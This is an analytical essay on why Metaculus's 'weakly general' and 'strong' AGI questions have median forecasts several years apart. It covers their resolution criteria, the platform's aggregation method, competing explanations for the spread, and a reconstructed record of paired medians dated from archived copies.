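# What the gap between stricter and looser AGI questions says about how forecasters read the wording

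## The two Metaculus questions and what separates them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI system that could handle the whole range of intellectual tasks a person can, but the term has no agreed definition. Many people still want to know when AGI will arrive, and one of the most quoted dates comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists the AGI question among the site's most cited.

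Metaculus runs two main questions on AGI. They have nearly the same title but quite different conditions, and forecasters expect the easier one to resolve years before the harder one. The size of that gap, and how it changes over time, is evidence about whether forecasters base their answers on the written conditions, some general view of AI progress, or just the word "AGI".

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Users enter probabilities rather than placing bets, and the site scores them once the outcome is known. Accurate forecasters climb leaderboards and sometimes win prizes. Every question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when it counts as answered. In its FAQ, Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract and treats the background text on a question's page as context only. Under these rules, someone who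 forecasts from their own idea of AGI instead of the criteria is forecasting the wrong thing, though it is hard to know how many people do this.

### How a date forecast becomes a community median

On a "when" question, forecasters draw a probability curve over possible dates, using one slider to move the peak and others to change the shape. They can combine up to five curves and weight each one, so someone who thinks AGI will come either very soon or after a long stall can enter a forecast with two peaks. The page then shows their median and quartiles next to the community's. If the date range has an open end, they can also put probability beyond it, which is where the chance that AGI never arrives would naturally go.

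In August 2025, the combined forecast for the strong question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), had a lower quartile of November 2027, a median of July 2032 and an upper quartile of December 2041, with 1.4% of the probability after 2199. The middle half of the forecast therefore covered about fourteen years, with a little over four and a half before the median and nearly nine and a half after it. A newspaper that reports only "2032" leaves out this spread.

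That point is the community median, the date by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the question will have resolved. To compute it, the site keeps only the latest forecast from each person and lines these up from oldest to newest. The forecast in position *n* gets a weight

$$w(n) \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

and the site averages everyone's curves using those weights. The median is the date at which the averaged cumulative curve passes 50%. It need not match the median of the individual forecasters' medians.

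The weights favor recent forecasts more heavily than the formula first suggests. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that on a question with *N* forecasters, about √*N* of them must update to change the result substantially. Each of the AGI questions has had roughly 1,700 or 1,800 forecasters, so that number is about 42. With 1,800 standing forecasts, the formula gives the newest 42 about two fifths of the total weight and the newest 60 a little over half. The forecast halfway down the list, when they are ordered by recency, has about four millionths of the weight of the newest one.

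The median can respond to news within days because it does not have to wait for a thousand people to log back in. But it reflects the opinions of several dozen recent visitors, who may not be the same people for both questions.

The site also automatically withdraws stale forecasts, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. This default has not yet affected either question, because both stay open until about 2200. Ten percent of their lifetime is about eighteen years, and neither question is half that old.

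### Where the questions came from

The weak question came first. It now has the title Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), and it opened on 18 January 2020. "Anthony" is the author's username, and he is almost certainly Aguirre. The original title had no "weakly" in it: the question began life as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*

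He said he wrote the question because he was impatient with expert surveys. In one he cited, half of AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth thought even odds would not come until 2100 or later. He hoped the Metaculus crowd could narrow the range. He conceded that AGI is hard to define, so he tied his definition to established benchmarks. Although the question carried the full AGI label, he wrote that it set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another Metaculus question, which was about parity between humans and machines in an adversarial test.

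Critics soon objected that these conditions were a long way from what most people mean by AGI, and that nobody knew what share of forecasters had read them closely. The strong question seems to have grown out of these objections. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster on the site, drafted it and took comments from others before it opened on 23 August 2020. Its full text also appears in a copy of the question on Manifold, a separate forecasting site, under the title *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*

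Each question has four clauses, a clause being one separate requirement within the resolution criteria.

| What the clause tests | Weak question (no. 3479) | Strong question (no. 5121) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio; one good demonstration is enough |
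| Common-sense reading | 90% on a robust Winograd Schema test, such as Winogrande | No clause |
| School mathematics | 75th percentile on the full SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | No clause |
| Video game | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | No clause |
| Robotics | No clause | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions |
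| Expert knowledge | No clause | 90% average, and at least 75% on every task, in a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Programming | No clause | 90% on interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark, counting only one answer per problem |

In a Turing test, human judges converse with a machine and with people and try to pick out the machine. The Loebner Prize was a long-running contest of this kind that offered a silver medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation. A Winograd schema is a sentence whose pronoun only makes sense to a reader with some everyday knowledge. For example, if the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" must be the trophy. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an old Atari game, notorious among researchers because the player goes so long without any reward. The Hendrycks question set, usually known as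 MMLU, contains multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects, from law to physics.

The text in the right-hand column cannot be exactly what forecasters saw in August 2020, because APPS dates from 2021 and the Ferrari clause mentions a "circa-2021" kit. The wording later changed again, and by February 2026 the knowledge clause no longer had its 75% floor, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

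The two questions also set different human standards. A typical college-educated person could easily complete the weak question's tasks. The strong question's tasks can be much harder, because they need only be completable "by at least some humans". Few graduates, for example, could score 90% across law, medicine and physics.

### One system, and three ways to resolve

Both questions demand a single unified system, so a chatbot combined with a separate chess engine would not qualify. The system should be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to report aloud on its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. Both questions add that this is not meant as a further test of introspection, only as a way to rule out a bundle of specialised parts.

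The two questions can resolve in similar ways, but they give a panel different roles, which could matter a great deal. Either question resolves if a public demonstration meets every clause, or if the developers state confidently and credibly that an existing system could do so. An AI therefore doesn't have to be tested on the Atari game if its developers are credible enough. The panel consists of the question's author and two AI experts he picks, and it decides by majority vote. On the weak question, it rules only if people dispute whether a system qualifies. On the strong question, it can rule without a dispute, and the question resolves by whichever comes first: the demonstration, the developers' statement or the panel's decision.

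In either case, the resolution date is the day the qualifying system and its capabilities first became public, even if the ruling comes later. A forecaster who takes the text seriously must therefore estimate both when a system will be able to do all this and whether anyone will show it, claim it or rule on it.

### The strong question could resolve first

Only the conversation clause in the "weak" question has a counterpart in the "strong" one. The strong question replaces the Winograd test, the SAT and the Atari game with other requirements, so despite the names, it doesn't include everything the weak question requires.

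This matters for the logic of the forecasts. Write $T_w$ and $T_s$ for the dates on which the weak and strong questions resolve. If every system that met the strong criteria also met the weak ones, $T_w$ could never come after $T_s$, and any consistent forecaster would have to accept

$$P(T_w \le t) \ge P(T_s \le t) \quad \text{for every date } t.$$

The weak median would then have to come first, or at least no later. Since the criteria are not nested, nothing forces this.

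A system could satisfy the strong question and still fail the weak one. A company might build a robot that talks convincingly for two hours, assembles the Ferrari and clears both benchmarks, but never work on the 1980s video game that the weak question requires. Or the underlying model might have been trained on most of the public internet, including far more than ten SAT exams, which the weak question forbids and the strong question does not. Developers seldom publish full lists of their training data, so it would be hard to show that a system meets the SAT condition even when it does.

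It is still reasonable to expect the weak question to resolve first. The robotics clause looks like the slowest of the eight, and a developer's statement could settle the awkward ones. But that expectation rests on a judgement about the tasks and about how people will apply the rules. A forecaster who puts the weak question years earlier is either making that judgement or going by the questions' names.

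### Markets, prices and dates

Other platforms run prediction markets on the same subject. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts for real money, mostly on yes-or-no events; Manifold works similarly with play money. When a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens trades at 60 cents, traders are treating the event as about 60% likely. That price gives the probability of one event by one deadline. Finding a median date requires a series of contracts with different deadlines; the median is the deadline at which the price crosses 50 cents.

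Manifold runs some markets directly on dates, but their headline figure is not a median. Its copy of the strong question has displayed an "expected" year of 2036.38, which is an average, and a long tail of late dates pulls an average later than the median. Comparing that figure with a Metaculus median would make the two crowds seem to disagree even if their probability distributions were identical.

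A smaller market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, depends on whether its author will feel comfortable applying the term AGI to the system that resolves the strong question. It has stood at 76% for "too weak". Only seven people had traded, so this is weak evidence, but those few were distinguishing between meeting the question's criteria and being AGI.

### The gap that needs explaining

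In late October 2025, the median forecast was October 2027 for the weak question and June 2033 for the strong one. The spread, which is the time between the two medians on the same day, was about 68 months.

The spread between the two questions' median dates can differ from the median forecast of how long the second system will take to follow the first. The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compared a spread of about 57 months with a third Metaculus question, on the number of months from weak AGI to "superintelligent" AI, where the community's answer was under 26. The poster had checked that the third question used the strong question's definition, but not which definition of weak AGI it used. One commenter pointed out that the median of a difference need not equal the difference of the medians. For example, if three equally likely futures have weak and strong dates of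 2027 and 2028, 2028 and 2040, and 2035 and 2036, the median dates are 2028 and 2036, eight years apart, but the median wait is one year.

The gap of five years or more could have at least three explanations. Forecasters may be predicting capability, treating the strong question as a higher threshold in their general view of AI progress. They may be predicting when someone will demonstrate that a system meets each criterion, in which case the strong question's requirement to assemble a model car could account for most of the gap. Or they may be responding to the labels, placing "general" some years after "weakly general" because it sounds like a later stage.

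In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that differing definitions cause only some of the disagreement over AGI dates. People with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different dates. Metaculus writes its definitions down, but a single spread of 68 months could come from any of the three ways of answering, or from a mixture of them.

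## What each explanation predicts for the spread

People have argued about whether Metaculus users read the conditions for nearly as long as the questions have existed. In October 2020, Linch warned readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, that they trusted forecasters too much (*Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020*). A commenter, jacobpfau, asked how reliable the Metaculus AGI median was. Another, matthew.vandermerwe, who thought the conditions matched AGI poorly, replied that it was unclear how many forecasters had read "this fine print". jacobpfau suspected that most regulars were used to checking how a question's conditions depart from its intent. Neither had data. jacobpfau was helping Matthew Barnett with a new AGI question at the time, and people who help draft questions probably read them more closely than most.

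The same doubt came up in a later exchange on the forum. An author had written that Metaculus forecasters expected AI "better than humans at all relevant tasks" in 2042. When a reader asked how that followed from the question's conditions, the author said he had thought that was what AGI meant. Another commenter said the answer depended on how much weight forecasters gave to the exact written conditions and how much to the question's "vibe", and expected the conditions to count for quite a bit. Still, the author had relied on the label "AGI" to interpret the forecast, and a forecaster could easily do the same when reading the question.

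By March 2023, the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) contained the beginnings of all three explanations. Jonathan Yan, going by the label, asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model. Erich Grunewald answered that the question was about "these specific resolution criteria" and quoted the four clauses. David Mathers pointed out that the benchmarks matter little in themselves, and that people presume the benchmarks correlate with the transformative abilities they care about. If forecasters share that presumption, they may treat the clauses as rough markers of general progress.

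Forecasters can forecast the label, the criteria or the capability. A crowd can include all three approaches, and one person can mix them. But each approach implies something different about how the medians should move, as simple models show.

### Forecasting the capability

Suppose that general AI capability is a single number, $c$, which grows by $g$ points a year. Question $i$ resolves when capability reaches a threshold $\theta_i$. The remaining time is then

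$$r_i = \frac{\theta_i - c}{g}.$$

In an invented example, capability is at 60 and grows by 10 points a year, the weak threshold is 80, and the strong threshold is 130. The weak question is then 2 years away and the strong question 7, so the spread is 5 years. The remaining-time ratio, which is the time left until the strong median divided by the time left until the weak one, is 3.5.

Good news about AI could change this forecast in two ways. A new model might be a year ahead of what people expected, which raises $c$ by 10. Or forecasters might decide that progress will be twice as fast from now on, which doubles $g$.

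| Case | Capability | Growth per year | Years to weak | Years to strong | Spread (years) | Remaining-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Capability jumps by 10 | 70 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Growth doubles | 60 | 20 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Both at once | 70 | 20 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 6 |

A jump leaves the spread alone and raises the ratio. Faster growth halves the spread and leaves the ratio alone. The algebra shows why:

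$$r_s - r_w = \frac{\theta_s - \theta_w}{g}, \qquad \frac{r_s}{r_w} = \frac{\theta_s - c}{\theta_w - c}.$$

The spread does not depend on current capability, and the ratio does not depend on growth. News about either one brings the weak date one year closer, so someone who watched only the weak question could not tell which kind of news had caused the change.

Forecasters don't know how fast AI will progress, but the formulas still hold if that is their only uncertainty. Faster growth then always means an earlier date on both questions, so the median date on each question is the date implied by the median growth rate. Uncertainty about where the thresholds lie is harder to handle, because it can affect one question and not the other.

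The ratio rises as time passes, even if neither forecast date changes. If a year passes and progress goes exactly as expected, capability rises from 60 to 70, the remaining times fall to 1 and 6 years, and the ratio rises from 3.5 to 6. In February 2025, for example, the weak median on Anthony's question was 21 October 2027 and the strong median was 31 July 2032, a ratio of about 2.8. If neither date had moved, the ratio would have reached about 8 by February 2027. A rise in the ratio is therefore informative only when compared with the rise that the passage of time alone would have produced.

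The model also has two unknowns, capability and growth, and only two medians to fit, so some combination will match almost any movement. Suppose the weak median stays 2 years away and the strong median moves from 7 years to 5. The formulas reproduce this if capability falls from 60 to about 47 while growth rises from 10 to about 17. It would be strange to draw both conclusions from the same news, so a strong median that moves alone looks like evidence against the capability explanation.

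Forecasters could more sensibly arrive at the same result by coming to believe that weakly general AI will speed up AI research. If growth stays at 10 until capability reaches 80 and then rises to about 17, the weak question still resolves in 2 years and the strong question in 5. Testing the capability explanation therefore means checking whether the news at the time gave forecasters a reason to revise their views in the way needed to produce the medians.

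All this assumes that the two questions lie on one scale, which their clauses do not guarantee. A capability forecaster has to believe that the various tests correlate closely enough for the difference not to matter, as in Mathers's comment.

### Forecasting the criteria

A forecaster who works from the clauses needs a date for each of them. A question with four clauses cannot resolve through a demonstration until a system meets the last one, so the resolution date is roughly

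$$T_i = \max(T_{i1}, T_{i2}, T_{i3}, T_{i4}),$$

where $T_{ik}$ is the date on which a system publicly meets clause $k$ of question $i$. The true date could be later, because one unified system has to meet all four, and the records might belong to different systems.

Invented numbers can again give 2 years for the weak question and 7 for the strong one. On the weak question, suppose the reading clause is within reach today, the mathematics clause is 1 year away, the game 1.5 years and the conversation 2. On the strong question, suppose the knowledge clause is within reach today, programming is 1 year away, the longer conversation 3 years and the model car 7. The spread is still 5 years, but different news would now change it.

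If a new model meets the programming clause tomorrow, neither median should move, however impressive the model is. If a robotics advance brings the car clause forward from 7 years to 4, the strong date moves by three years, the weak date doesn't change, and the spread falls to 2 years. If a bigger advance brings the car clause forward to next year, the strong date moves only to year 3, because the two-hour conversation is then the last clause to be met.

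Progress can also widen the spread. Suppose a chatbot passes the weak question's conversation test tomorrow. The weak date moves from 2 years away to 1.5, because the Atari game is now the last clause to be met. The strong date is still 7 years away, so the spread grows from 5 years to 5.5. On these numbers, the gap between the two medians would widen if language models improved quickly and robots did not.

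Uncertainty softens the rule that only the last clause matters. If the clause dates are independent of each other, the chance that the question has resolved by date $t$ is the product of the chances for the separate clauses:

$$P(T_i \le t) = \prod_{k=1}^{4} P(T_{ik} \le t).$$

Suppose that by some date the car clause has a 50% chance of being met and the other three have 95% each. Multiplying these gives about a 43% chance that all four are met. Making the other three certain raises this to 50%, whereas raising the car clause to 70% brings it to 60%. News about the slowest clause therefore matters most, but news about the others still has some effect. If no clause is clearly the slowest, all of them matter, and the median date for meeting them all is later than the median for any single clause. For example, four independent clauses that each have even odds by 2030 have a 6% chance of all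 being met by then. In practice the clauses are surely correlated, since the same model might bring several of them closer, and this shortens the delay.

Applying this model to real medians requires knowing which clause forecasters expect to be met last, and people who read the fine print disagree about that. jacobpfau thought that the weak question would be far from AGI without the *Montezuma's Revenge* clause. A trader on the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. But in November 2025 the estimate on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which sets a limit of 30 minutes, was 29 April 2026. The weak question allows almost 100 hours of play, yet its median was about a year and a half later. If the two crowds agreed about the game, forecasters on the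 weak question expected another clause to be met last. However, the game question had only 62 forecasters, and they may have had in mind a specialised program that could do nothing else.

Other readers of the clauses expect the delay to come from something other than a lack of capability. In one forum exchange, a commenter noted that mainstream chatbots would fail a Turing test however capable they were, because a judge could ask for instructions on making chemical weapons and the refusal would reveal that it was a machine. The other participant agreed and named the limit on SAT exams in the training data as a second obstacle. If one of these is the last obstacle, a criteria forecaster should pay little attention to new models and a lot to what companies choose to build and disclose.

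The same goes for whether anyone is trying to meet the criteria. In another thread, a commenter suggested that further training an existing model such as GPT-5 on the SAT, the Winograd sentences and the Atari game might let it meet those clauses without becoming good at much else. Someone replied that nobody seemed to be doing this. Whether anyone does might move a criteria forecaster's date by a year or more, while a capability forecaster can ignore it.

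A credible statement from developers can also resolve either question, so a forecaster should use the expected date of a demonstration or of such a statement, whichever is earlier. Someone who has read every word of the rules but expects them to be applied generously might forecast an early date and barely react to news about the Atari game.

Metaculus lets users list "key factors" that they think drive a question. In October 2025, the top ones on Anthony's weak AGI question included agents that can reliably carry out more than 50 steps, contracts for computing power, and export controls on chips. None concerned a clause in the resolution criteria. This fits the capability explanation better than the criteria explanation, but only slightly, because the serious entries had one vote or none. A factor about an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna had 22 votes.

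### Forecasting the label

People use the term "AGI" vaguely, as *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* points out, so a label forecaster has a lot of freedom in interpreting it. They might pick up a date for AGI from interviews, headlines or friends, then put "weakly general" AI somewhat earlier because it sounds like a stage on the way to AGI.

Suppose that such a forecaster expects AGI in 7 years and weakly general AI in 2, and then a series of confident interviews with company executives brings the AGI date down to 5 years. If the forecaster places weakly general AI five years before AGI, the weak date moves to today and the spread stays at 5 years. If the forecaster instead places it two sevenths of the way to AGI, the weak date moves to about 1.4 years and the spread shrinks to about 3.6. Someone who saw only the medians would mistake the fixed gap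 for a jump in capability and the fixed proportion for faster growth.

Yan's comment suggests that the spread could also widen without any new result on the Turing test. If enough people start to describe existing systems as an early form of AGI, a label forecaster should move the weak date close to the present and may leave the strong date where it was. In the criteria model, the spread widens in the same way when a chatbot passes the conversation test.

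The label explanation makes its most distinctive predictions about pairs of questions. Two questions with the same clauses should have different medians if their titles differ, while two with the same title should have roughly the same median even if their clauses differ, for example because only one requires a robot.

### Why the size of the spread cannot settle it

Each explanation can easily account for a spread that stays at five years for a long time. Capability may have jumped while expected growth stayed the same. No important news may have come out about the last clause of either question. Or forecasters may think of "weakly general" AI as something that comes about five years before AGI.

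Copying can also keep the spread stable. In the 2020 thread, jacobpfau noticed people "piling in on the median" on some questions. Pablo Stafforini replied that this could be reasonable for someone who thinks the crowd knows better. jacobpfau accepted that copying usually improves an individual's forecast, but said that it dilutes the forecasts of people who know something and disagree. Metaculus also gives extra weight to recent forecasts, including copied ones. If many visitors to both AGI questions copy the current median, both medians will change slowly, and the spread will look stable whatever better-informed forecasters think about the clauses.

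jacobpfau suggested that Metaculus could make users give a reason for each update, such as "New Probability Calculation" or "Updated to Median". Such a record would help a great deal here, because it would separate forecasters who had looked at new evidence from those who had looked at the crowd.

A change in the spread is no easier to interpret. The spread narrows if forecasters expect faster progress, if robotics advances, or if label forecasters shift their dates in proportion. It widens if forecasters expect slower progress, if chatbots meet the weak question's clauses while robots lag behind, or if commentators start calling current systems AGI. Checking what happened just before the medians moved helps only a little, because a major model release tends to bring better benchmark scores, new expectations about growth and a round of articles about AGI in the same week.

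### Observations that can separate the explanations

It is more useful to find events that change one thing and leave the others alone.

| What happens | Forecasting the capability | Forecasting the criteria | Forecasting the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model is better at most tasks | Both medians come closer, by similar amounts or in similar proportion | A median moves only if the model affects that question's last clauses | Both medians come closer if people describe the model as near AGI |
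| A robot assembles the model car, with no other progress | Little change in either median | The strong median comes much closer; the weak median stays | Little change in either median |
| Metaculus removes the car clause and keeps the title | Little change, unless the clause had raised the threshold | The strong median comes much closer | No change |
| Metaculus changes the title and keeps the clauses | No change | No change | The median moves toward the date that the new words suggest |
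| An executive announces AGI without new results | Little change | Little change, unless it could count as a developers' statement | Medians come closer, perhaps mainly the weak one |

News about one clause is the most common of these events and the hardest to isolate. A robot that could build the Ferrari from printed instructions would probably run on a better general model, so a capability forecaster would have reason to react too. The weak question can serve as a control. If the strong median moves by years and the weak median hardly moves, the clause is the more likely explanation. If both medians move earlier, the robot may have changed people's view of AI in general.

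An edit to a clause gives cleaner evidence, because a change to a web page is not news about AI. But the clause has to matter to the resolution date. When the strong question's knowledge clause lost its 75% floor, a criteria forecaster who expected the robot to come last had no reason to react, and neither did anyone else. A flat median after that edit would therefore fit all three explanations. Removing the car clause would be a far better test.

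The best test of the label explanation is a question whose label changed while its clauses stayed the same, as happened with the weak question. The conditions that a commenter copied out under Linch's post in October 2020 defined "an artificial general intelligence". The version that Grunewald pasted under Leong's post in March 2023 had the same four clauses but defined an "AI system". Forecasters who go by the capability or the criteria should have ignored the change, but the words "weakly general" give those who go by the label a reason to choose an earlier date.

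Even a clean change takes time to show up, because about 40 people have to update their forecasts before either median shifts substantially. A flat median the morning after an edit may only mean that few people have reread the page.

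## Assembling the two series of medians

Testing these predictions requires both medians from the same day, for as many days as possible. Metaculus has the full history of each question. Articles and archived web pages preserve the medians for scattered days, and those readings are easy to date to the wrong year.

### The platform's own record

Metaculus (2023) launched an API, which lets programs request data directly, with aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions. According to a guide hosted by Mintlify, a request for a single post returns the full history of its community prediction. Two requests, for questions 3479 and 5121, should be enough to get both series. Each needs a token, a kind of password. People who don't write code can use the history download instead.

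The two histories will not have the same timestamps, because different people update each question at different times. The pair for a given day is the last median on or before that day from each history.

Older scripts may no longer work, because a Metaculus notice about API changes lists both the recency-weighted and the unweighted community prediction among the removed fields. Anyone repairing one must pick the right replacement. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a forum post about yes-or-no questions, distinguishes the community prediction from the "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to people with good track records and pushes the result toward the extremes. A series that switched from one to the other halfway would jump even if nobody had changed their mind. Checking any download against a few independently dated readings is sensible, especially since a change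 to a question's answer range could also distort the data.

The AGI Timelines Dashboard, a website that collects AGI forecasts from several platforms, also has a data file, which is convenient for comparing platforms. But its Metaculus numbers come from Metaculus, so a match between the two shows only that the numbers were copied correctly.

### Archived copies and articles

An archived copy is most useful when it is dated and shows both medians. Longterm Wiki saved Metaculus's list of AGI questions on 20 March 2026, with medians of 11 April 2028 for the weak question and August 2032 for the strong one. The copy of Anthony's question with the 68-month spread is undated, but its news panel includes articles from 29 October 2025. The copy therefore dates from that day or later, and probably not much later, since the panel shows recent news.

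Plain-text copies of the question pages don't preserve the chart. Longterm Wiki's copy of the strong question, from 15 March 2026, includes the dates on the chart's horizontal axis but not the curve. An old Metaculus page for the weak question, still under its original title, includes all the criteria but no median.

Articles go back further but are vaguer. In 2023, The Decoder, a technology news site, gave medians of January 2026 for weak AGI and October 2031 for the stricter question. It said the weak median had been October 2042 "about a year ago", which puts that reading in 2022, give or take a few months. Leong's title from March 2023 has weak AGI two years away and AGI ten. If Leong rounded both numbers to the nearest year, the gap could have been seven to nine years.

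The evidence for 2020 and 2021 is thinner still. Someone who looked back over the chart, apparently the one for the weak question, reported a low of 2032 in August 2020 and a later high of 2047 by October 2021. Neither value comes with a median for the strong question from the same month.

Some quoted medians can be used only if we know when they were recorded. The description of the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gives a weak median of 18 October 2025 "at the time of market creation", so we need to look up when the market opened. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives a pair of medians, 14 April 2026 and 26 January 2031, for which we also need the recording date.

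### Dating a copy by its forecaster count

The date a search engine gives for a web page may be the day it last visited the page, even if the text it stored is much older. One copy of the strong question on Metaculus is dated October 2025 and has a median of 29 November 2031. Someone who trusted that date might pair this median with the weak median from the end of that month, 17 October 2027, and get a spread of 49 months. That spread would be 19 months too small, because the strong median at the time was June 2033.

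The mistake is clear from the number of forecasters. This copy has 1,421, but Metaculus's copy from August 2025 already had 1,741. The total should only go up, apart from the occasional deleted account, so this copy must be older.

Two other Metaculus copies of the strong question help to date the copy with 1,421 forecasters. They show 1,437 forecasters on 22 December 2024 and 1,499 on 22 February 2025, an average of one new forecaster a day. At that rate, the copy with 1,421 would date from about 6 December 2024.

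| Question | Forecasters | Median | Date attached to the copy | Date that the count suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1,421 | 29 Nov 2031 | Oct or Nov 2025 | Early Dec 2024 |
| Strong | 1,437 | 1 Jan 2032 | 22 Dec 2024 | No conflict |
| Strong | 1,499 | 4 Apr 2030 | 22 Feb 2025 | No conflict |
| Strong | 1,741 | Jul 2032 | 9 Aug 2025 | No conflict |
| Weak | 1,516 | 12 Nov 2027 | Sep or Nov 2025 | Before mid-July 2025 |
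| Weak | 1,523 | 21 Oct 2027 | Feb or Nov 2025 | Before mid-July 2025 |
| Weak | 1,663 | 2 May 2027 | 18 Jul 2025 | No conflict |
| Weak | 1,674 | 19 Apr 2027 | 31 Aug 2025 | No conflict |

The weak question has the same problem. Metaculus's copy with 1,516 forecasters has dates from autumn 2025, but the question already had 1,663 forecasters on Metaculus in July 2025.

This method is good at catching an error of a year but poor at finding the exact day, because the rate at which questions gain forecasters varies so much. The strong question gained nearly one and a half forecasters a day between February and August 2025, while the weak question gained only 11 in the six weeks to Metaculus's copy of 31 August. The anchor dates could also be wrong, though they reassuringly fall in the same order as the counts. The copy from 22 December 2024 also has a banner asking for feedback on Metaculus's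 Quarterly Cup, which would make sense near the end of a quarter.

Newer copies often round the number of forecasters to "1.7k" or "1.8k", which hides months of growth. They still give the exact number of comments, which can be used instead. The weak question had 565 comments at the end of October 2025, 592 on 20 March 2026 and 617 in a copy dated 20 June 2026.

### Why both medians must come from one day

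The strong median can move by months within a few weeks. It was April 2033 in Longterm Wiki's copy from 26 February 2026, September 2032 on 15 March and August 2032 on 20 March. The number of comments stayed at 650 throughout, so the median can move without new comments.

The medians from the winter of 2024–25 are harder to pair. A copy of the weak question from that winter, with 1,554 forecasters, has a median of 11 December 2026. The spread is 61 months if we use the strong median from 22 December 2024 and 40 months if we use the one from 22 February 2025, a difference of 21 months. Because the date of the weak copy is uncertain, neither spread belongs in the record.

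Medians read on different days can still be compared if at least one of them was stable. For summer 2025, the strong reading comes from 9 August and the weak readings from 18 July and 31 August. The weak median moved by only 13 days between those two dates, so the spread is 62 or 63 months, depending on which weak reading is used.

The side panel on a question's page lists related questions and their medians, but in a saved copy these may be older than the rest of the page, so they may not provide same-day pairs. Metaculus's copy of the weak question with 1,523 forecasters shows a weak median of 21 October 2027 and, in the side panel, a strong median of 31 July 2032. Search results date the copy to February 2025, and measuring from then gives a ratio of about 2.8 for this pair. But the strong question's own page showed a median of 4 April 2030 on 22 February 2025.

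The whole copy seems more likely to be from late 2024 than from late February, because it has 1,523 forecasters and should be older than the copy with 1,554, which is apparently from that December or January. If so, the pair is genuine and the ratio was nearer 2.7. If the copy is from late February, the panel was out of date and the true spread was under 30 months instead of 57.

The strong median for late October 2025, June 2033, also comes from a side panel. A separate reading from November was June 2033 too, so the October value is less likely to be stale.

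### Two candidates for the latest reading

Metaculus's list of AGI questions gives two different pairs of medians for 26 July 2026. The first pair is 23 August 2028 for the weak question and October 2032 for the strong one. The second is 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. The choice of pair matters because the gap is 50 months in the first and 38 in the second.

When the second pair was recorded, the weak question had 682 comments and the strong one had 670. Metaculus's copy dated 20 June 2026 had 617 and 654, with medians of 23 June 2028 and February 2033. The September 2027 pair has higher comment counts, so it was recorded after that copy.

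This copy is probably later than July as well. The weak question gained 25 comments in the three months before 20 June, then 65 more by the time of the copy. If the copy is from 26 July, those 65 came in five weeks, at almost seven times the earlier rate. If it is from mid-October, the rate only about doubled. The stored copy has an October date, and the July date in search results could easily be left over from an earlier visit, when the list still had the other pair.

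The lower quartile for the weak question in this copy is 23 September 2026, which suggests that the copy is from before October. If it is from October, a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. This is possible, because the resolution date can precede the ruling. Someone who thinks a qualifying system is already out should put probability in the past, and old forecasts may have some there too. But in the copies from summer 2025 and June 2026, the lower quartile was at least four months after the copy's date. August or September would fit both this clue and the earlier one fairly well.

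Judging by the comment counts, 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030 are probably the latest pair. The August 2028 pair is closer to the June values, but placing it first for that reason would assume that the medians move smoothly, and the record is meant to show how they move. The comment counts are better evidence because they don't depend on the medians. A comment count from the other copy, or the API history, would settle the order.

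### The paired record

In the table, "reported" marks a reading without an exact forecaster or comment count to check it against. The calculations use the 15th when only the month is known and the middle of the year when only the year is known.

| Reading date | Weak median | Strong median | Spread (months) | Remaining-time ratio | Source | Confidence in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2020 | 2032 | No reading | None | None | Reported | Low |
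| Oct 2021 | 2047 | No reading | None | None | Reported | Low |
| About 2022 | Oct 2042 | No reading | None | None | The Decoder | Low |
| 31 Oct 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | About 144 | About 3.1 | Reported | Medium |
| Mar 2023 | 2 years away | 10 years away | About 96 | About 5 | Leong's title | Medium |
| 2023 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 | 69 | 2.9 to 3.8 | The Decoder | Year only |
| Late 2024 | 21 Oct 2027 | 31 Jul 2032 | 57 | About 2.7 | Metaculus, side panel | Low |
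| Early 2025? | 14 Apr 2026 | 26 Jan 2031 | 57 | About 5 | *Forecasting AGI* | Low |
| Aug 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 | Jul 2032 | 63 | 4.2 | Metaculus, two copies | High |
| About 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 | 68 | 3.9 | Anthony, side panel | High |
| Nov 2025 | 10 Nov 2027 | Jun 2033 | 67 | 3.8 | Reported | Medium |
| 20 Mar 2026 | 11 Apr 2028 | Aug 2032 | 52 | 3.1 | Longterm Wiki | High |
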